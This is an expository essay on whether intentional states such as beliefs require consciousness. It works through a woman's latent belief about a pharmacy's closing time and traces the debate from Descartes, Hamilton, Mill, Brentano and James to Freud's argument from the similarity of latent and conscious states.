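# Whether intentional states require consciousness: the argument from the similarity of conscious and latent states

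## Beliefs that are not before the mind

At any moment a person knows, believes and intends far more than she is thinking about. Suppose a woman read some weeks ago that the pharmacy near her flat closes at six, and today she has a prescription to collect. From lunch onwards she works on a budget without thinking about the pharmacy. At twenty past five she leaves work early because the pharmacy closes at six. The closing time may come back to her as she gets up, or she may leave without thinking of it. Either way, what she read is part of the reason she leaves, and it would be natural to say that she knew the closing time at three o'clock, when she was thinking only about the budget.

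Cases like hers raise the old question of whether a mental state can be about something, here a pharmacy and its hours, while it is not conscious. Some philosophers hold that it cannot, or that it can only through some tie to conscious states. Others hold that being about something and being conscious are separable. The classic argument for this view is Freud's, which starts from ordinary memories that no one is recalling at the time.

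### What the belief is about

A belief is an intentional state, which means a state that is about something. Desires and intentions are also intentional states. "Intentional" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. What an intentional state represents is its content. The content of the woman's belief is that the pharmacy closes at six. States of different kinds can share that content. A colleague with a prescription to collect may fear that the pharmacy closes at six, and the pharmacist may be glad that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* gives the example of one man who believes that he will soon be bald and another who fears that he will.

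Another way to pick out intentional states, which the same entry takes from the philosopher John Searle, is by their conditions of satisfaction, meaning what must be the case for them to be true or fulfilled. The woman's belief is true if the pharmacy closes at six, and false if it has switched to winter hours. Her intention to collect the prescription is fulfilled only if she collects it. She would be more drastically wrong if the pharmacy had shut for good last Friday, since her belief would be about a business that no longer exists. Two states can also be about the same thing but differ in content. If the pharmacy is the oldest shop in the street, it does not follow that she believes that the oldest shop in the street closes at six, since she may have no idea how old it is.

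### Two senses of "conscious"

"Conscious" is a harder term because people use it in more than one sense. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block calls the ordinary concept a mongrel and distinguishes several notions within it, two of which matter here.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when one sees red or has a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action.

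Phenomenal and access consciousness normally occur together, but Block argues that they are distinct by describing cases in which they would not. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess well when an experimenter presses them to say whether an X or an O is there. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X comes to him without any visual experience of it. The patient's visual information would then be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block grants that no such patient seems to exist, but his argument requires only that one be possible. For the reverse case, he describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside the window for some time. On Block's reading,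 the person was hearing the drill all along, but the noise became available for comment only at noon.

Whether the woman's belief about the pharmacy is access-conscious depends largely on what "available" means, and Block changed his mind about that. In 1995 he defined an access-conscious state as, roughly, one poised for the control of speech, reasoning and action. Her belief meets that condition all afternoon, since at three o'clock she could have told anyone who asked when the pharmacy closes. His later definition requires that the system actually be broadcasting the content for use. He made the change because he wanted access consciousness to be the closest functional counterpart of experience, and an experience happens at a time, whereas being poised is only a disposition. On the later definition, which is more useful for beliefs like this, her belief was not access-conscious at three.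 It became access-conscious only when she next thought of it, if she ever did.

The dispute over intentional states is chiefly about phenomenal consciousness, so "consciousness" without a qualifier will mean phenomenal consciousness. At three o'clock there was something it was like to be the woman, who was facing the glare of the screen and a column of figures that did not add up. But there seems to have been nothing it was like for her to believe that the pharmacy closes at six.

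### Standing, latent and repressed states

Philosophers call a belief occurrent while its content is at the front of the subject's mind. A standing belief, which many writers call dispositional, is one the subject keeps whether or not she is thinking of it. At three o'clock the woman has only the standing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous although the judgment rarely comes to mind. It compares such beliefs with the fact that Corina runs a six-minute mile, which is true even while she is asleep, provided that there are conditions in which she would run one.

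The label "dispositional" can mislead because it also names a theory. Dispositionalists hold that believing something just is having certain tendencies. The woman tends to answer "six" when asked, to plan her day around that hour, and to be surprised if she finds the door locked at half past five. Representationalists hold that she stores a representation of the closing time in memory and retrieves it when she needs it. The distinction between standing and occurrent belief is neutral between these theories, and on either one she can believe at three o'clock that the pharmacy closes at six.

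According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers also think that a belief guides action, so that a person typically behaves in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true, and that she treats the belief as settled when she deliberates. The woman wants her prescription and believes that the pharmacy closes at six, so she intends to leave early. If she works out whether she has time for another coffee, she takes the closing time as given.

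She presumably also believes that the pharmacy closes before seven, before eight and before nine, although she has never consciously thought so, and it would be strange if her memory held a separate entry for each. Philosophers call such beliefs implicit or tacit, and they disagree about how many of them a person has. Her belief about six o'clock avoids this difficulty because she once had the thought consciously and can have it again.

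A latent state is one that persists and can affect thought or action while it is not conscious. "Standing" and "latent" therefore mean different things. The woman's belief is standing for as long as she keeps it, but latent only while she is not thinking about it. An unconscious state may also be active. Berger (2014), in *Mental States, Conscious and Nonconscious*, mentions the familiar experience of leaving a hard mathematical problem alone and having the solution come to mind later. He thinks it reasonable to explain this by unconscious thought about the problem during the break. If he is right, some thinking goes on unconsciously, whereas the woman's pharmacy belief at three o'clock seems to be merely stored.

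The word "latent" comes from Freud. In *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis* (1912), he describes an idea that is conscious, absent the next moment, and later conscious again, unchanged, through memory rather than a new perception. He calls the idea latent during the interval and says we have no means of guessing in what form it existed then. He divides latent ideas into those that return without difficulty, which he calls preconscious, and those that stay out of consciousness however strong they become, because something in the person resists them. His example of the second group is a hysterical patient who vomits because of the idea that she is pregnant, which she does not know she has. By the time of *The Ego and the Id* (1923), he had narrowed "latent" to what is capable of becoming conscious and contrasted it with "repressed".

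A repressed state is an unconscious state that forces in the person actively keep from becoming conscious. In the pharmacy case, the woman is busy, so she is not thinking of the closing time. No such forces keep it from her mind, and one question from a colleague would make her think of it. A reader who suspects that psychoanalysts invented their patients' repressed ideas can still accept everything in this case.

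Another reason repressed states would make a poor test case is that, even if they exist, they may be phenomenally conscious. Block points out that a desire is unconscious in Freud's sense when the person cannot freely use it in reasoning or report it, which is a lack of access. A person might repress a vivid mental image because they could not cope with it, yet the image might remain an experience throughout.

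### Three ways to require consciousness

The sentence "intentional states require consciousness" can express at least three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- The actuality claim: every intentional state is itself conscious.
- The accessibility claim: every intentional state can become conscious.
- The subject claim: only a subject with some conscious states can have intentional states.

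If the woman was in a state at three o'clock that was about the pharmacy but not conscious, the actuality claim is false. Its defenders must say either that the belief was in some way conscious all afternoon, or that what she had at three o'clock was only a condition of her brain, not yet about anything, that would later produce a conscious thought about the pharmacy. Pointing out that she could have reported the closing time at any moment would not help them, because that makes the belief conscious in Block's 1995 sense of access, while the actuality claim concerns experience.

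The case is compatible with the accessibility claim, because her belief becomes conscious without effort. Searle, who defends a version of this claim, can agree that she believed it all afternoon. An intentional state that could never become conscious would challenge his view, but testing his view this way requires saying what "can" means. A question or a glance at the clock is enough to make the woman's belief conscious, whereas Freud's patient needs a course of analysis. No one seems able to bring the early stages of visual processing to mind, and philosophers disagree about whether those stages are intentional states.

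The afternoon at the office does not count against the subject claim either, because the woman is awake and has experiences throughout. Her night is harder to reconcile with it, because in dreamless sleep she presumably has no conscious states, yet she still knows when the pharmacy closes. The claim is compatible with her whole story, but only if it requires subjects to be conscious at some time, and not necessarily when they have the belief.

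The actuality claim implies the other two. If each of a subject's intentional states is conscious, then each of them can be, and a subject that has any such state has a conscious state. Neither of the weaker claims implies the other. A person with a conscious life might also have intentional states that could never become conscious, which would fit the subject claim but refute the accessibility claim. It also seems conceivable that all of a creature's intentional states could become conscious although none ever does, which would fit the accessibility claim but refute the subject claim. Refuting the actuality claim with an example like the pharmacy therefore does not by itself refute the other two.

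Some philosophers hold that a state's content ultimately comes from consciousness, which is a further kind of dependence that can overlap with these three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) formulates a moderate version, on which every intentional state either consists in phenomenal consciousness or owes its content at least partly to states that do. Someone who accepts this can say that the woman's latent belief is about the pharmacy because of the conscious thoughts it would produce. The thesis need not imply the subject claim, since in Uriah Kriegel's version the conscious states that matter belong to a possible ideal interpreter of the subject, who may be someone else.

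### What depends on the answer

Whether latent beliefs are mental affects what psychology can explain. Freud complained in 1912 that anyone who equates "mental" with "conscious" denies psychology the right to explain memory by its own means. In the pharmacy case, a psychologist would like to explain why the woman left early by citing what she read on a door weeks before. If nothing mental connects her reading to her leaving while she is thinking of other things, that link has to be explained by physiology.

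The answer also affects which things can have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes two hypothetical cases. One is a robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula of water and uses it to answer questions. The other is an alien called Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, though nobody knows what goes on inside his head. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes that tax returns are due on April 15. If the subject claim is true, he believes this only if there is, at least some of the time, something it is like to be Rudolfo. If the claim is false, he may believe it even if he has never had an experience, and the same may hold for the robot's belief about water.

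## The Cartesian view: all mental states are conscious

According to the long-standing Cartesian view, all mental states are conscious. On this view, a mental state must be conscious while the person is in it, so at three o'clock the woman believed nothing about the pharmacy, even if she had the thought consciously last month or could have it again in a moment. The actuality claim is this view applied to beliefs and intentions.

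The view is named after Descartes but does not depend on the rest of his philosophy. John Locke also held it, and used it against Descartes. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he argued that nothing can be in the mind unless the mind perceives it, and that infants therefore have no innate principles, since they perceive none. He accepted the consequence that ideas "in" memory are actually nowhere, and wrote that to have them there means only that the mind has a power to revive them.

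### Descartes on acts and powers

In his replies to critics, published with the *Meditations* in 1641, Descartes defined thought as whatever is in us in such a way that we are immediately aware of it. He meant this to cover willing, imagining and sensing as well as reasoning. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that an infant in the womb has the power of thought without being aware of it. Descartes replied that we are always aware of the mind's acts as they occur, but may become aware of its powers only when we set about using them.

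The Cartesian can use the distinction between acts and powers to account for knowledge that a person is not currently using. Descartes himself applied it to innate ideas, which he compared to gout. Babies in a family prone to gout do not suffer from it in the womb, but they are born with a tendency to contract it. Likewise, the woman at three o'clock has a power to think that the pharmacy closes at six. Since a power is not a thought, the rule that all thoughts are conscious does not apply to it.

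Sleep was harder for Descartes to explain, because he also held that the mind never stops thinking. He concluded that people have conscious thoughts even in the deepest sleep but forget them, since the sleeping brain does not keep the traces that memory requires. Later defenders of the Cartesian view repeatedly appealed to forgetting, usually without holding that the mind is always thinking.

Other passages seem to conflict with the definition. Descartes thought that we judge the size and distance of what we see by rapid, habitual reasoning that we mistake for simple seeing. In the *Discourse on Method* he remarked that many people do not know what they believe, because believing something and knowing that one believes it are different acts of thought. Simmons (2012), in *Cartesian Consciousness Reconsidered*, grants that he seems to posit many unconscious thoughts. She argues that he still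 never wavered in holding that all thought is conscious, and that he could maintain this because he had the means to distinguish types and degrees of consciousness. A thought may be only faintly conscious, or it may blend with surrounding thoughts so that the person cannot pick it out, which Simmons calls phenomenal confusion. The habitual judgment of distance would then be part of what seeing a tower is like, although the viewer could not separate it from the colours and shapes.

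According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness*, the purely psychological concept of consciousness begins with Descartes and, in England, with the Cambridge Platonists, and at first remained largely unanalysed. Descartes explains consciousness as a person's awareness of her own thought, which is not obviously the same as phenomenal consciousness. An early dispute arose from this difference. Ignace-Gaston Pardies, a Jesuit writing about animal minds, described a "sensible perception" in which one perceives an object without also perceiving the perceiving. The Cartesian Antoine Dilly accused him of admitting unconscious thought. Thomas, who has studied the dispute, thinks the charge was mistaken, because for Pardies such perceptions are conscious and lack only the reflexive perception that goes with attention.

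If Thomas is right about this, the Cartesian view can accommodate much of what people call unconscious, because it may be experience that nobody attended to, such as hearing the pneumatic drill that Block's talker notices only at noon. Stored beliefs are harder to accommodate this way. To treat the woman's belief about the pharmacy as faintly conscious all afternoon, a Cartesian would have to say the same of everything else she knows, including the multiplication table and the names of her cousins. It seems better for a Cartesian to treat stored beliefs as what Descartes called powers.

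Simmons's reading also raises a problem about intentionality. The philosopher David Rosenthal has argued that if consciousness is essential to being mental, no one can explain consciousness informatively. The blog post *Explaining Cartesian Consciousness* points out that on Simmons's reading Descartes can do so, since a thought is conscious because it represents itself as well as its object. But this explanation assumes that thoughts represent things, so one may ask why a state could not represent the pharmacy without also representing itself. The bare definition of thought does not rule that out.

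### Hamilton's three degrees of latency

Sir William Hamilton, the Scottish philosopher who lectured on metaphysics at Edinburgh from 1836, made the first sustained case in Britain against the Cartesian view. He complained that his countrymen had hardly mentioned the question of whether the mind acts or changes without being conscious of it, and that when they did, they dismissed the idea as unintelligible or absurd. He told his students that German philosophers had long since concluded that the mind does so.

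Hamilton distinguished three degrees of mental latency. The lowest is knowledge not in use. A man knows a language even while he is thinking of something else, because he can use it when he likes. Hamilton thought no one disputed this, and he mentioned it chiefly to prepare his students for the other two degrees.

At the next degree, the mind holds whole systems of knowledge that it cannot ordinarily reach but that come out in fever, madness or sleepwalking. In one case Hamilton collected, the Comtesse de Laval talked in her sleep in a language that her servants could not identify, until a nurse from Brittany recognised it as Breton. The countess had spoken only Breton as a small child, in the family that nursed her, but understood none of it when awake. In another case, which came from Coleridge, an illiterate young woman in a German town recited Latin, Greek and Hebrew while ill with a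 nervous fever. A physician found that as a girl she had lived with an old pastor who used to walk by the kitchen door reading aloud from his books, and the physician matched many of her ravings to passages in them. These are old anecdotes, and Coleridge heard his as local talk a year or two after the event. Even taken at face value, they show only that something survived for years and could produce speech.

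Hamilton was mainly concerned with the highest degree of latency, at which unconscious mental activity goes on in everyday life and can be detected only through its conscious effects. One of his arguments comes from Leibniz. A person on the shore hears the roar of the sea, which consists of the noise of many waves, but cannot hear any single wave at that distance. Hamilton reasoned that if each wave made no impression at all, all of them together would make none, so each must affect the mind below the level of consciousness.

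His best-known example concerns the association of ideas. One day he thought of Ben Lomond, a mountain near Glasgow, and immediately afterwards of the Prussian system of education, though the two are unrelated. He then remembered that he had met a German on the summit during his last visit. He concluded that thoughts of the German, Germany and Prussia must have carried his mind from the mountain to the schools, although he had not been conscious of any of them. He compared this to a row of touching billiard balls. When a ball strikes one end of the row, the ball at the far end rolls away while those between stay where they are.

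### Mill: forgotten thoughts and changes in the nerves

In *Sir William Hamilton's Doctrine of Unconscious Mental Modifications*, a chapter of his 1865 book against Hamilton, John Stuart Mill argued that none of this requires unconscious states of mind. He took the first two degrees together. The man, while not using a language he knows, and the countess, while awake, each had a capacity for certain thoughts, and a capacity is not a thought going on unnoticed. Mill observed that he was capable of being poisoned by prussic acid, but that this capacity was not something constantly happening in his body without his perceiving it. Similarly, a seated man's power to walk across the room is not a latent act of walking.

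Mill offered two explanations of how the thought of Ben Lomond led to the thought of Prussia. The first was that the intermediate ideas may have been conscious for an instant and then forgotten. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart had already proposed something similar, and Hamilton had rejected it because he held that consciousness requires memory. He said that a conscious thought that left no memory even a moment later would contradict everything we know about consciousness.

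Hamilton's previous lecture, on sleep, undermines this claim. In it he described Oporinus, a scholar and printer of Basle, who was reading a manuscript aloud to a bookseller at an inn after a long day's ride. When the bookseller asked about a word, he discovered that Oporinus was asleep, and once awake, Oporinus had no memory of what he had been reading. Hamilton concluded that the mind can be active and leave no memory of it, and he used the story to argue that the mind may be conscious throughout sleep. If a sleeper can forget what he has just read aloud, it is hard to see why someone awake could not forget a fleeting thought of Germany.

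Mill's other explanation was that the missing links were states of the nerves, not ideas, and so were never conscious. On this view, each conscious thought follows a state of the nerves. Suppose that the nervous state belonging to "Ben Lomond" led to the one belonging to "the German", and so on to Prussia, so fast that the intermediate states did not last long enough to produce their usual thoughts. The causal chain would still be complete, with physical links where Hamilton had put mental ones. Mill compared this to a soldier who is wounded in the heat of battle and feels nothing. If the soldier had felt the pain such a wound normally causes, he would surely have noticed and remembered it. Mill therefore thought it more likely that the nerves of the injured part were affected as usual but the nervous centres were too busy for any sensation to arise. He was willing to accept Hamilton's latent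 modifications as "unconscious modifications of the nerves", the only form in which he could give them a distinct meaning.

Hamilton's anecdote is compatible with all of these accounts. He worked out the intermediate links afterwards from his memory of the German rather than observing them, and he could have done so whether they were unconscious ideas, forgotten ideas or changes in the nerves. On Mill's first explanation, the thought of Germany was conscious and then forgotten, so every link was a conscious intentional state. On his second, some links were only changes in the nerves and were not conscious, so the view that all mental states are conscious holds only if Mill is also right that these links were not mental.

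Mill's physiology was typical of its time. Birkbeck's history of the unconscious describes nineteenth-century attempts to combine the associationist theory of memory, which Mill shared, with research on "nerve substance". On this approach, many chains of association continue as an organic operation of the brain whether or not the thoughts become conscious. The English physiologist William Carpenter called this unconscious cerebration. Writers could agree on the phenomena and the brain's role in them but disagree about whether to call the process thinking.

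### Brentano's four routes

The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano gave the Cartesian view its most careful defence in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which also brought the concept of intentionality into modern philosophy. Brentano opposed the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley and others who held that thinking is based on unconscious processes. *Brentano on “Unconscious Consciousness”* emphasises how much his theory requires, since every mental state must include an awareness of the subject who has it and must itself be an object of consciousness.

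Brentano used "consciousness" for any mental act directed at an object, so asking whether there are unconscious mental acts meant asking, in his words, whether there is an unconscious consciousness. He said that this, though it sounds absurd, is no more contradictory than an unseen act of seeing. He therefore did not claim that his definition settled the question, but asked how anyone could prove that there are unconscious mental acts, and identified four possible ways.

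One way to argue for unconscious mental acts is to show that a known fact can only be the effect of one. Hamilton's argument from the train of thought is of this kind. Brentano set three conditions for such an argument to succeed. First, the fact must be well established, which rules out the clairvoyance and premonitions that some authors cited. Second, the unconscious act must explain the fact by laws like those that govern conscious thought, since an act that follows no known laws can explain anything. Third, no other explanation may be available. He thought that every example failed one of these conditions, often because forgotten thoughts or acquired dispositions would explain the fact equally well. He allowed that we possess a store of knowledge while we are thinking of other things, but he regarded this as a disposition to certain acts of thinking, not as an act of thinking itself.

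A clock strikes while a man is reading. The sound reaches his ears as usual, but he reports hearing nothing. One might infer from the usual cause that he had the usual sensation, but unconsciously. Brentano answers that the man may have heard the clock consciously without noticing it, that is, without singling it out or comparing it with anything. Or he may have had no sensation, because an equal stimulus need not have an equal effect on someone whose mind is occupied.

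If awareness of a mental act weakened faster than the act itself, a weak enough act would occur without any awareness of it. Brentano replied that the two are always equally strong. A faint hearing comes with an equally faint awareness of hearing, so the awareness disappears only when the hearing does. His reply rests on a claim about faint sensations that would be difficult to check. It is also not obvious how to extend it to a belief about closing times, since such a belief does not seem to be loud or faint.

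The infinite regress objection is the most serious of the four, because it starts from the Cartesian view's own claim that all mental acts are conscious. Suppose a man hears a bell. If the claim is true, he is aware of hearing it. That awareness is also a mental act, so he must be aware of it too, and so on. Either an infinite series of acts accompanies every sound he hears, or the series stops at an act of which he is not aware.

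Brentano stopped the regress at the first step by denying that the man's hearing and his awareness of it are two acts. They are a single act, with the bell's sound as its primary object and itself as its secondary object, so there is no further act to be aware of. Brentano also had a reason for this that did not depend on the regress. No one can be aware of a hearing without being aware of what he hears. If the awareness were a separate act, the sound would be present to the man twice, once in the hearing and again in the awareness of it, but he does not experience it twice. Brentano added that this inner awareness is not observation. Someone who tries to observe his own anger finds it already fading, but he was aware of being angry without trying.

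The answer to the regress shows that all mental acts could be conscious without there being infinitely many of them, but not that they all are. Brentano's evidence that an act includes awareness of itself comes from inner perception, which reaches only acts of which the person is aware. This evidence would miss any acts that lacked the secondary object. His case for the universal claim therefore rests on the failure of the other three routes, mostly that of arguments from effects to causes.

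### James's replies to the proofs

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James listed ten arguments for unconscious mental states and rejected them all. He warned that distinguishing conscious from unconscious mental states would turn psychology into "a tumbling-ground for whimsies", because a theorist could credit the mind with whatever he liked and explain its absence from experience by calling it unconscious. One of the ten is Hamilton's argument from the missing link, to which James gave both of Mill's replies.

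Leibniz's argument from the waves comes first on the list. James called the reasoning a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a collection is true of each of its members. If a pound weight is just enough to tip a balance, an ounce alone does not move it at all, although it may contribute to the movement once the other fifteen are there. Similarly, one wave may affect the nerve and help cause a sensation when the rest arrive, without causing a small perception of its own. James's objection seems right, since the argument gave no other reason to believe in the small perceptions.

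Another of the proofs concerns skill. A practised pianist can play a familiar piece while she talks to a friend. When she was learning, each movement took deliberate perception and decision. Her playing is still intelligent, so it seems that perceptions and decisions must still guide it, unconsciously. James replied that she may make them consciously but so quickly and inattentively that she doesn't remember them. He also suggested that they may belong to a consciousness split off from the one that is talking, which he took seriously because of recent French work on hysterical patients. The second suggestion is technically consistent with the Cartesian view, because the states are conscious, but the woman who would report on her experience is not conscious of them. This raises the question of what could count as evidence that a state is conscious in nobody.

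The proof closest to the pharmacy case starts from what people know without thinking of it. A man may be unable to say whether a door in his house opens to the left or the right, yet he never reaches for the wrong side. According to this argument, most knowledge is potential at any given time but still influences what people think and do, so a great mass of unconscious ideas must be steadily influencing conscious thought. James denied that there is any such mass. He held that each thing a person learns changes how her brain reacts to the world. She may therefore act much as she would if she were thinking of what she had learned, without having any idea of it. The same change explains why she can recall it at will. Following the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, James called this change a predisposition to produce the conscious idea. He insisted that a predisposition is only an arrangement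 of molecules in certain tracts of the brain, not an unconscious idea.

On James's account, reading the notice changed the woman's brain, and at twenty past five that change helps to get her out of her chair. If it also makes her think that the pharmacy closes at six, that thought is a mental state, and until then she had no mental state with that content.

### Contradiction and disposition

One recurring claim in these replies is that the phrase "unconscious mental state" is a contradiction in terms, like "unfelt pain". Another is that what persists while a person is thinking of something else is only a bodily disposition to have the conscious state again. The writers did not always distinguish the two claims. Mill made a point about both meaning and physiology when he said that he could attach no distinct meaning to latent modifications except as changes in the nerves. Ryan (1979), in *Mill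 on Hamilton’s Philosophy*, notes that neither Mill nor Hamilton drew the modern line between empirical psychology and philosophical questions about what is intelligible.

If there is a contradiction, it has to come from the meaning of "mental". A Cartesian can use the word only for conscious states, as Descartes defined "thought" by awareness. But that rule does not settle whether the woman's condition at three o'clock was about the pharmacy, or whether it would have been false if the pharmacy closed at five. This is roughly why Freud later treated the appeal to definition as a matter of convention. It is also implausible that ordinary usage already contains the contradiction, since saying that she knew the closing time all afternoon does not sound like saying that a bachelor is married.

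Brentano's own concept of mind may leave room for unconscious mental states. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, interprets it on the model of the concept of water. People first pick out water as the clear, drinkable liquid they are acquainted with, but what makes something water is that it is H2O, so muddy water is still water. On Kriegel's interpretation, people likewise first pick out the mental as what they meet in inner perception, but its underlying nature is intentionality. A state that was about something would therefore be mental even if no one could perceive it inwardly. Brentano thought there were no such states, but on this reading he needed evidence for that. To show that the idea of an unconscious mental state is contradictory, a Cartesian would have to show that a state cannot be about anything unless it is conscious, and none of the definitions does so.

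The appeal to dispositions is much stronger, because everyone agrees that learning changes the brain. The Cartesian must first show that the disposition can do everything the supposed latent belief does. Mill's comparisons make this look easier than it is. A man's susceptibility to prussic acid has no effect on him until he swallows some, and his power to walk has none while he sits. But the woman may leave at twenty past five without the closing time coming to mind. What she read has then affected what she does, although she has not exercised her disposition to think of it consciously. James saw this and attributed to the brain a tendency to produce action as well as thought. The effects of that tendency also depend on what else is true of her. If she had collected the prescription at lunchtime, the same trace in her brain would not have made her leave her desk, and if she had wanted to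 catch the pharmacist on his way out, it would have made her leave later. So the trace combines with her desires as a belief with that content would. Perhaps physiology can explain each of these effects without mentioning what the trace is about, but neither Mill nor James had such an explanation.

The Cartesian also has to show that the disposition is *only* bodily, which does not follow from its being an arrangement of molecules. Descartes could say that it does, because he thought no arrangement of matter is a thought. James, too, generally wrote of conscious thoughts as accompanying brain processes rather than being identical to them. But many who now find the Cartesian view attractive believe that a conscious thought about the pharmacy is itself a brain state, so they cannot rule out latent beliefs just because what persists is physical. They have to explain why the woman's brain state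 when she thinks of the pharmacy at twenty past five is about the pharmacy, while another state that was produced by the same notice and sends her to the same place is about nothing.

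## The similarity argument, premise by premise

Freud agreed with Mill and James that something preserves a memory between the times we are conscious of it, but he disagreed with them about what it is. Mill called it a capacity, and James called it an arrangement of molecules. Freud thought it had so much in common with a conscious thought that psychologists should class the two together. He argued this in 1912, 1915 and 1923, with a different emphasis each time.

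### Memory and post-hypnotic suggestion

*A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis* begins with an idea that leaves consciousness and later returns through memory. Freud expects a philosopher to object that nothing mental existed in between, only a physical disposition to have the idea again. He replies that this theory about the body goes far beyond psychology and begs the question by assuming that "conscious" and "mental" mean the same thing.

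Neither answer refutes Mill or James. If psychologists should keep out of physiology, they have no more right to deny that there is such a disposition than to assert it. James also did not rely only on the meaning of "mental", since he explained recall in terms of the brain. Freud seems to have recognised that recall fits either account. He concedes that if memory were the only evidence, calling latent ideas unconscious would be an uninteresting matter of classification. In *"Unconscious" as "Mental and Not Conscious"*, part of a study of Freud as a philosopher, Jerome Wakefield (2018) quotes a lecture from 1933 in which Freud is still cautious, writing that we could say latent ideas had become unconscious if it were certain that they are still something mental.

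He had better evidence in post-hypnotic suggestion, which the French neurologist Hippolyte Bernheim demonstrated at Nancy. The hypnotist orders someone to do something at a set time after waking, perhaps half an hour. The person wakes and remembers nothing of the hypnosis. At the set time, the impulse to do it suddenly comes into his mind, and he does it consciously but without knowing why.

LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* reproduces a livelier version that Freud wrote in 1938. A doctor leaves his umbrella in a hospital ward, hypnotises a patient and tells him to hold it open over the doctor's head when the doctor returns. The doctor goes out, and when he comes back, the patient is no longer under hypnosis but does as he was told. When the doctor asks why, the patient is embarrassed and says he thought that, as it was raining, the doctor would want to open the umbrella before going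 out.

The patient is conscious of opening the umbrella but not of the order to do so. The order explains why he opens it, so Freud concludes that the idea of the order was "active and unconscious at the same time".

According to Wakefield, Freud relied on active states because a Cartesian can easily dismiss an inactive memory as a tract of the brain that can cause a conscious thought. An active state, in this sense, is roughly one whose content is interacting with other contents at that moment, with results that show at least partly in consciousness. In the hypnosis case, the patient's behaviour matches the doctor's order in several ways. He picks up the umbrella, does so when the doctor returns, and holds it over the doctor's head. A disposition to recall the order would not explain this, because he does not recall it. A Cartesian could follow James and say that the hypnosis left a tendency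 to act in the brain, but it is hard to specify that tendency without repeating what the doctor said.

The patient might have remembered the order and followed it to be obliging. This is less of a worry in the pharmacy case, since the woman has no one to oblige. If she leaves at twenty past five without thinking of the closing time, her knowledge of it is also both active and unconscious. Wakefield points out that Freud himself thought ordinary examples were enough. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Freud wrote that normal waking life would prove that unconscious mental processes exist, even without evidence from dreams or hysteria.

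### What latent states share with conscious ones

Freud wrote in his 1912 paper that the thoughts behind a dream "differ in no respect" from the products of ordinary conscious activity, and that they may have been conscious earlier in the day. Three years later, in *Das Unbewusste* ("The Unconscious"), he applied this idea of likeness to latent states more widely. The essay's opening section defends the claim that there are unconscious mental states.

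Freud observes there that consciousness holds very little at any one moment, so most of what we call conscious knowledge must be latent for long periods. The philosopher can now restate the objection by saying that latent memories are no longer mental, but are residues of bodily processes from which something mental can arise again. Freud first replies that a latent memory is the residue of a *mental* process. This does not help him much, since a residue need not be the same sort of thing as what left it, just as the ash left by a fire is not itself a fire.

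He puts more weight on a dilemma. The objector has tacitly equated the mental with the conscious. If he offers the equation as a truth about the mind, he begs the question of whether everything mental is conscious. If he offers it as a convention about the use of a word, no one can refute it, but one may ask whether it is useful. Freud thinks it is not, and gives four reasons:

- It breaks up mental continuities.
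- It leads to the insoluble difficulties of psychophysical parallelism, the doctrine that mental and bodily events run side by side without acting on each other.
- It overrates consciousness without any clear justification.
- It makes psychologists abandon their subject too early, with nothing from other fields to compensate them.

He is aware that the dispute may now be merely verbal, so he suggests setting aside the word "mental" and asking what anyone knows for certain about latent states. He says that their physical nature is completely inaccessible, and that no idea from physiology or chemistry gives us any notion of what they are. But they have many points of contact with conscious processes. With some work, conscious processes can take their place, and every category that we apply to conscious mental acts also applies to them, so we can describe them as ideas, strivings or decisions.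 He adds that some latent states differ from conscious ones only in lacking consciousness. He concludes that psychologists should not hesitate to study latent states in the closest connection with conscious acts.

Much of this has held up, but his remark about physiology reflects what people knew in 1915. Neuroscientists have since learned a good deal about how brains store memories. In any case, not knowing a state's physical nature is no reason to think it has a mental one. The argument has to rest on what latent states share with conscious ones.

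In *The Ego and the Id*, Freud says that most people with a philosophical education find the idea of a mental state that is not conscious so absurd that they think logic alone can refute it. He could end the dispute by calling latent and repressed states "psychoid", meaning mind-like, and keeping "mental" for conscious states. He rejects this because it would make explanations endlessly awkward and obscure what he calls the one important fact, that these states agree with acknowledged mental states in almost every respect other than consciousness.

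A footnote in the same book considers a different compromise, on which supposedly unconscious states are conscious to a very low degree. Freud replies that one might as well argue that, because light ranges from a glare to a glimmer, there is no darkness. He also thinks a consciousness of which one knows nothing is more absurd than an unconscious mental state. The comparison shows that a scale of brightness can have a zero, but it does not show that any mental state is at zero. This gap hardly matters for stored beliefs, since there is little reason to think the woman was very faintly conscious of the pharmacy all afternoon.

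### The argument set out

Freud never laid the argument out in steps or gave it a name. "Similarity argument" simply describes how it works. It has three premises.

1. Existence premise: between a person's conscious thoughts of something, a state persists that explains recall and influences what she thinks and does.
2. Likeness premise: this state has the organisation of a conscious intentional state.
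3. Kind premise: organisation, not consciousness, makes a state an intentional state.
4. Conclusion: the persisting state is an intentional state, although it is not conscious.

Freud concludes that latent states are mental, and he does not use the word "intentional". But ideas, strivings and decisions are all about something. A Cartesian who reserves "mental" for conscious states still has to say whether the woman's state at three o'clock was about the pharmacy.

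The existence premise is the least controversial. Mill and James both accept that reading the notice left the woman with something she did not have before. Mill suggests that a thought may be conscious for an instant and then forgotten. Even if she had such a thought as she got up from her desk, something must have lasted from the day she read the notice for the thought to occur.

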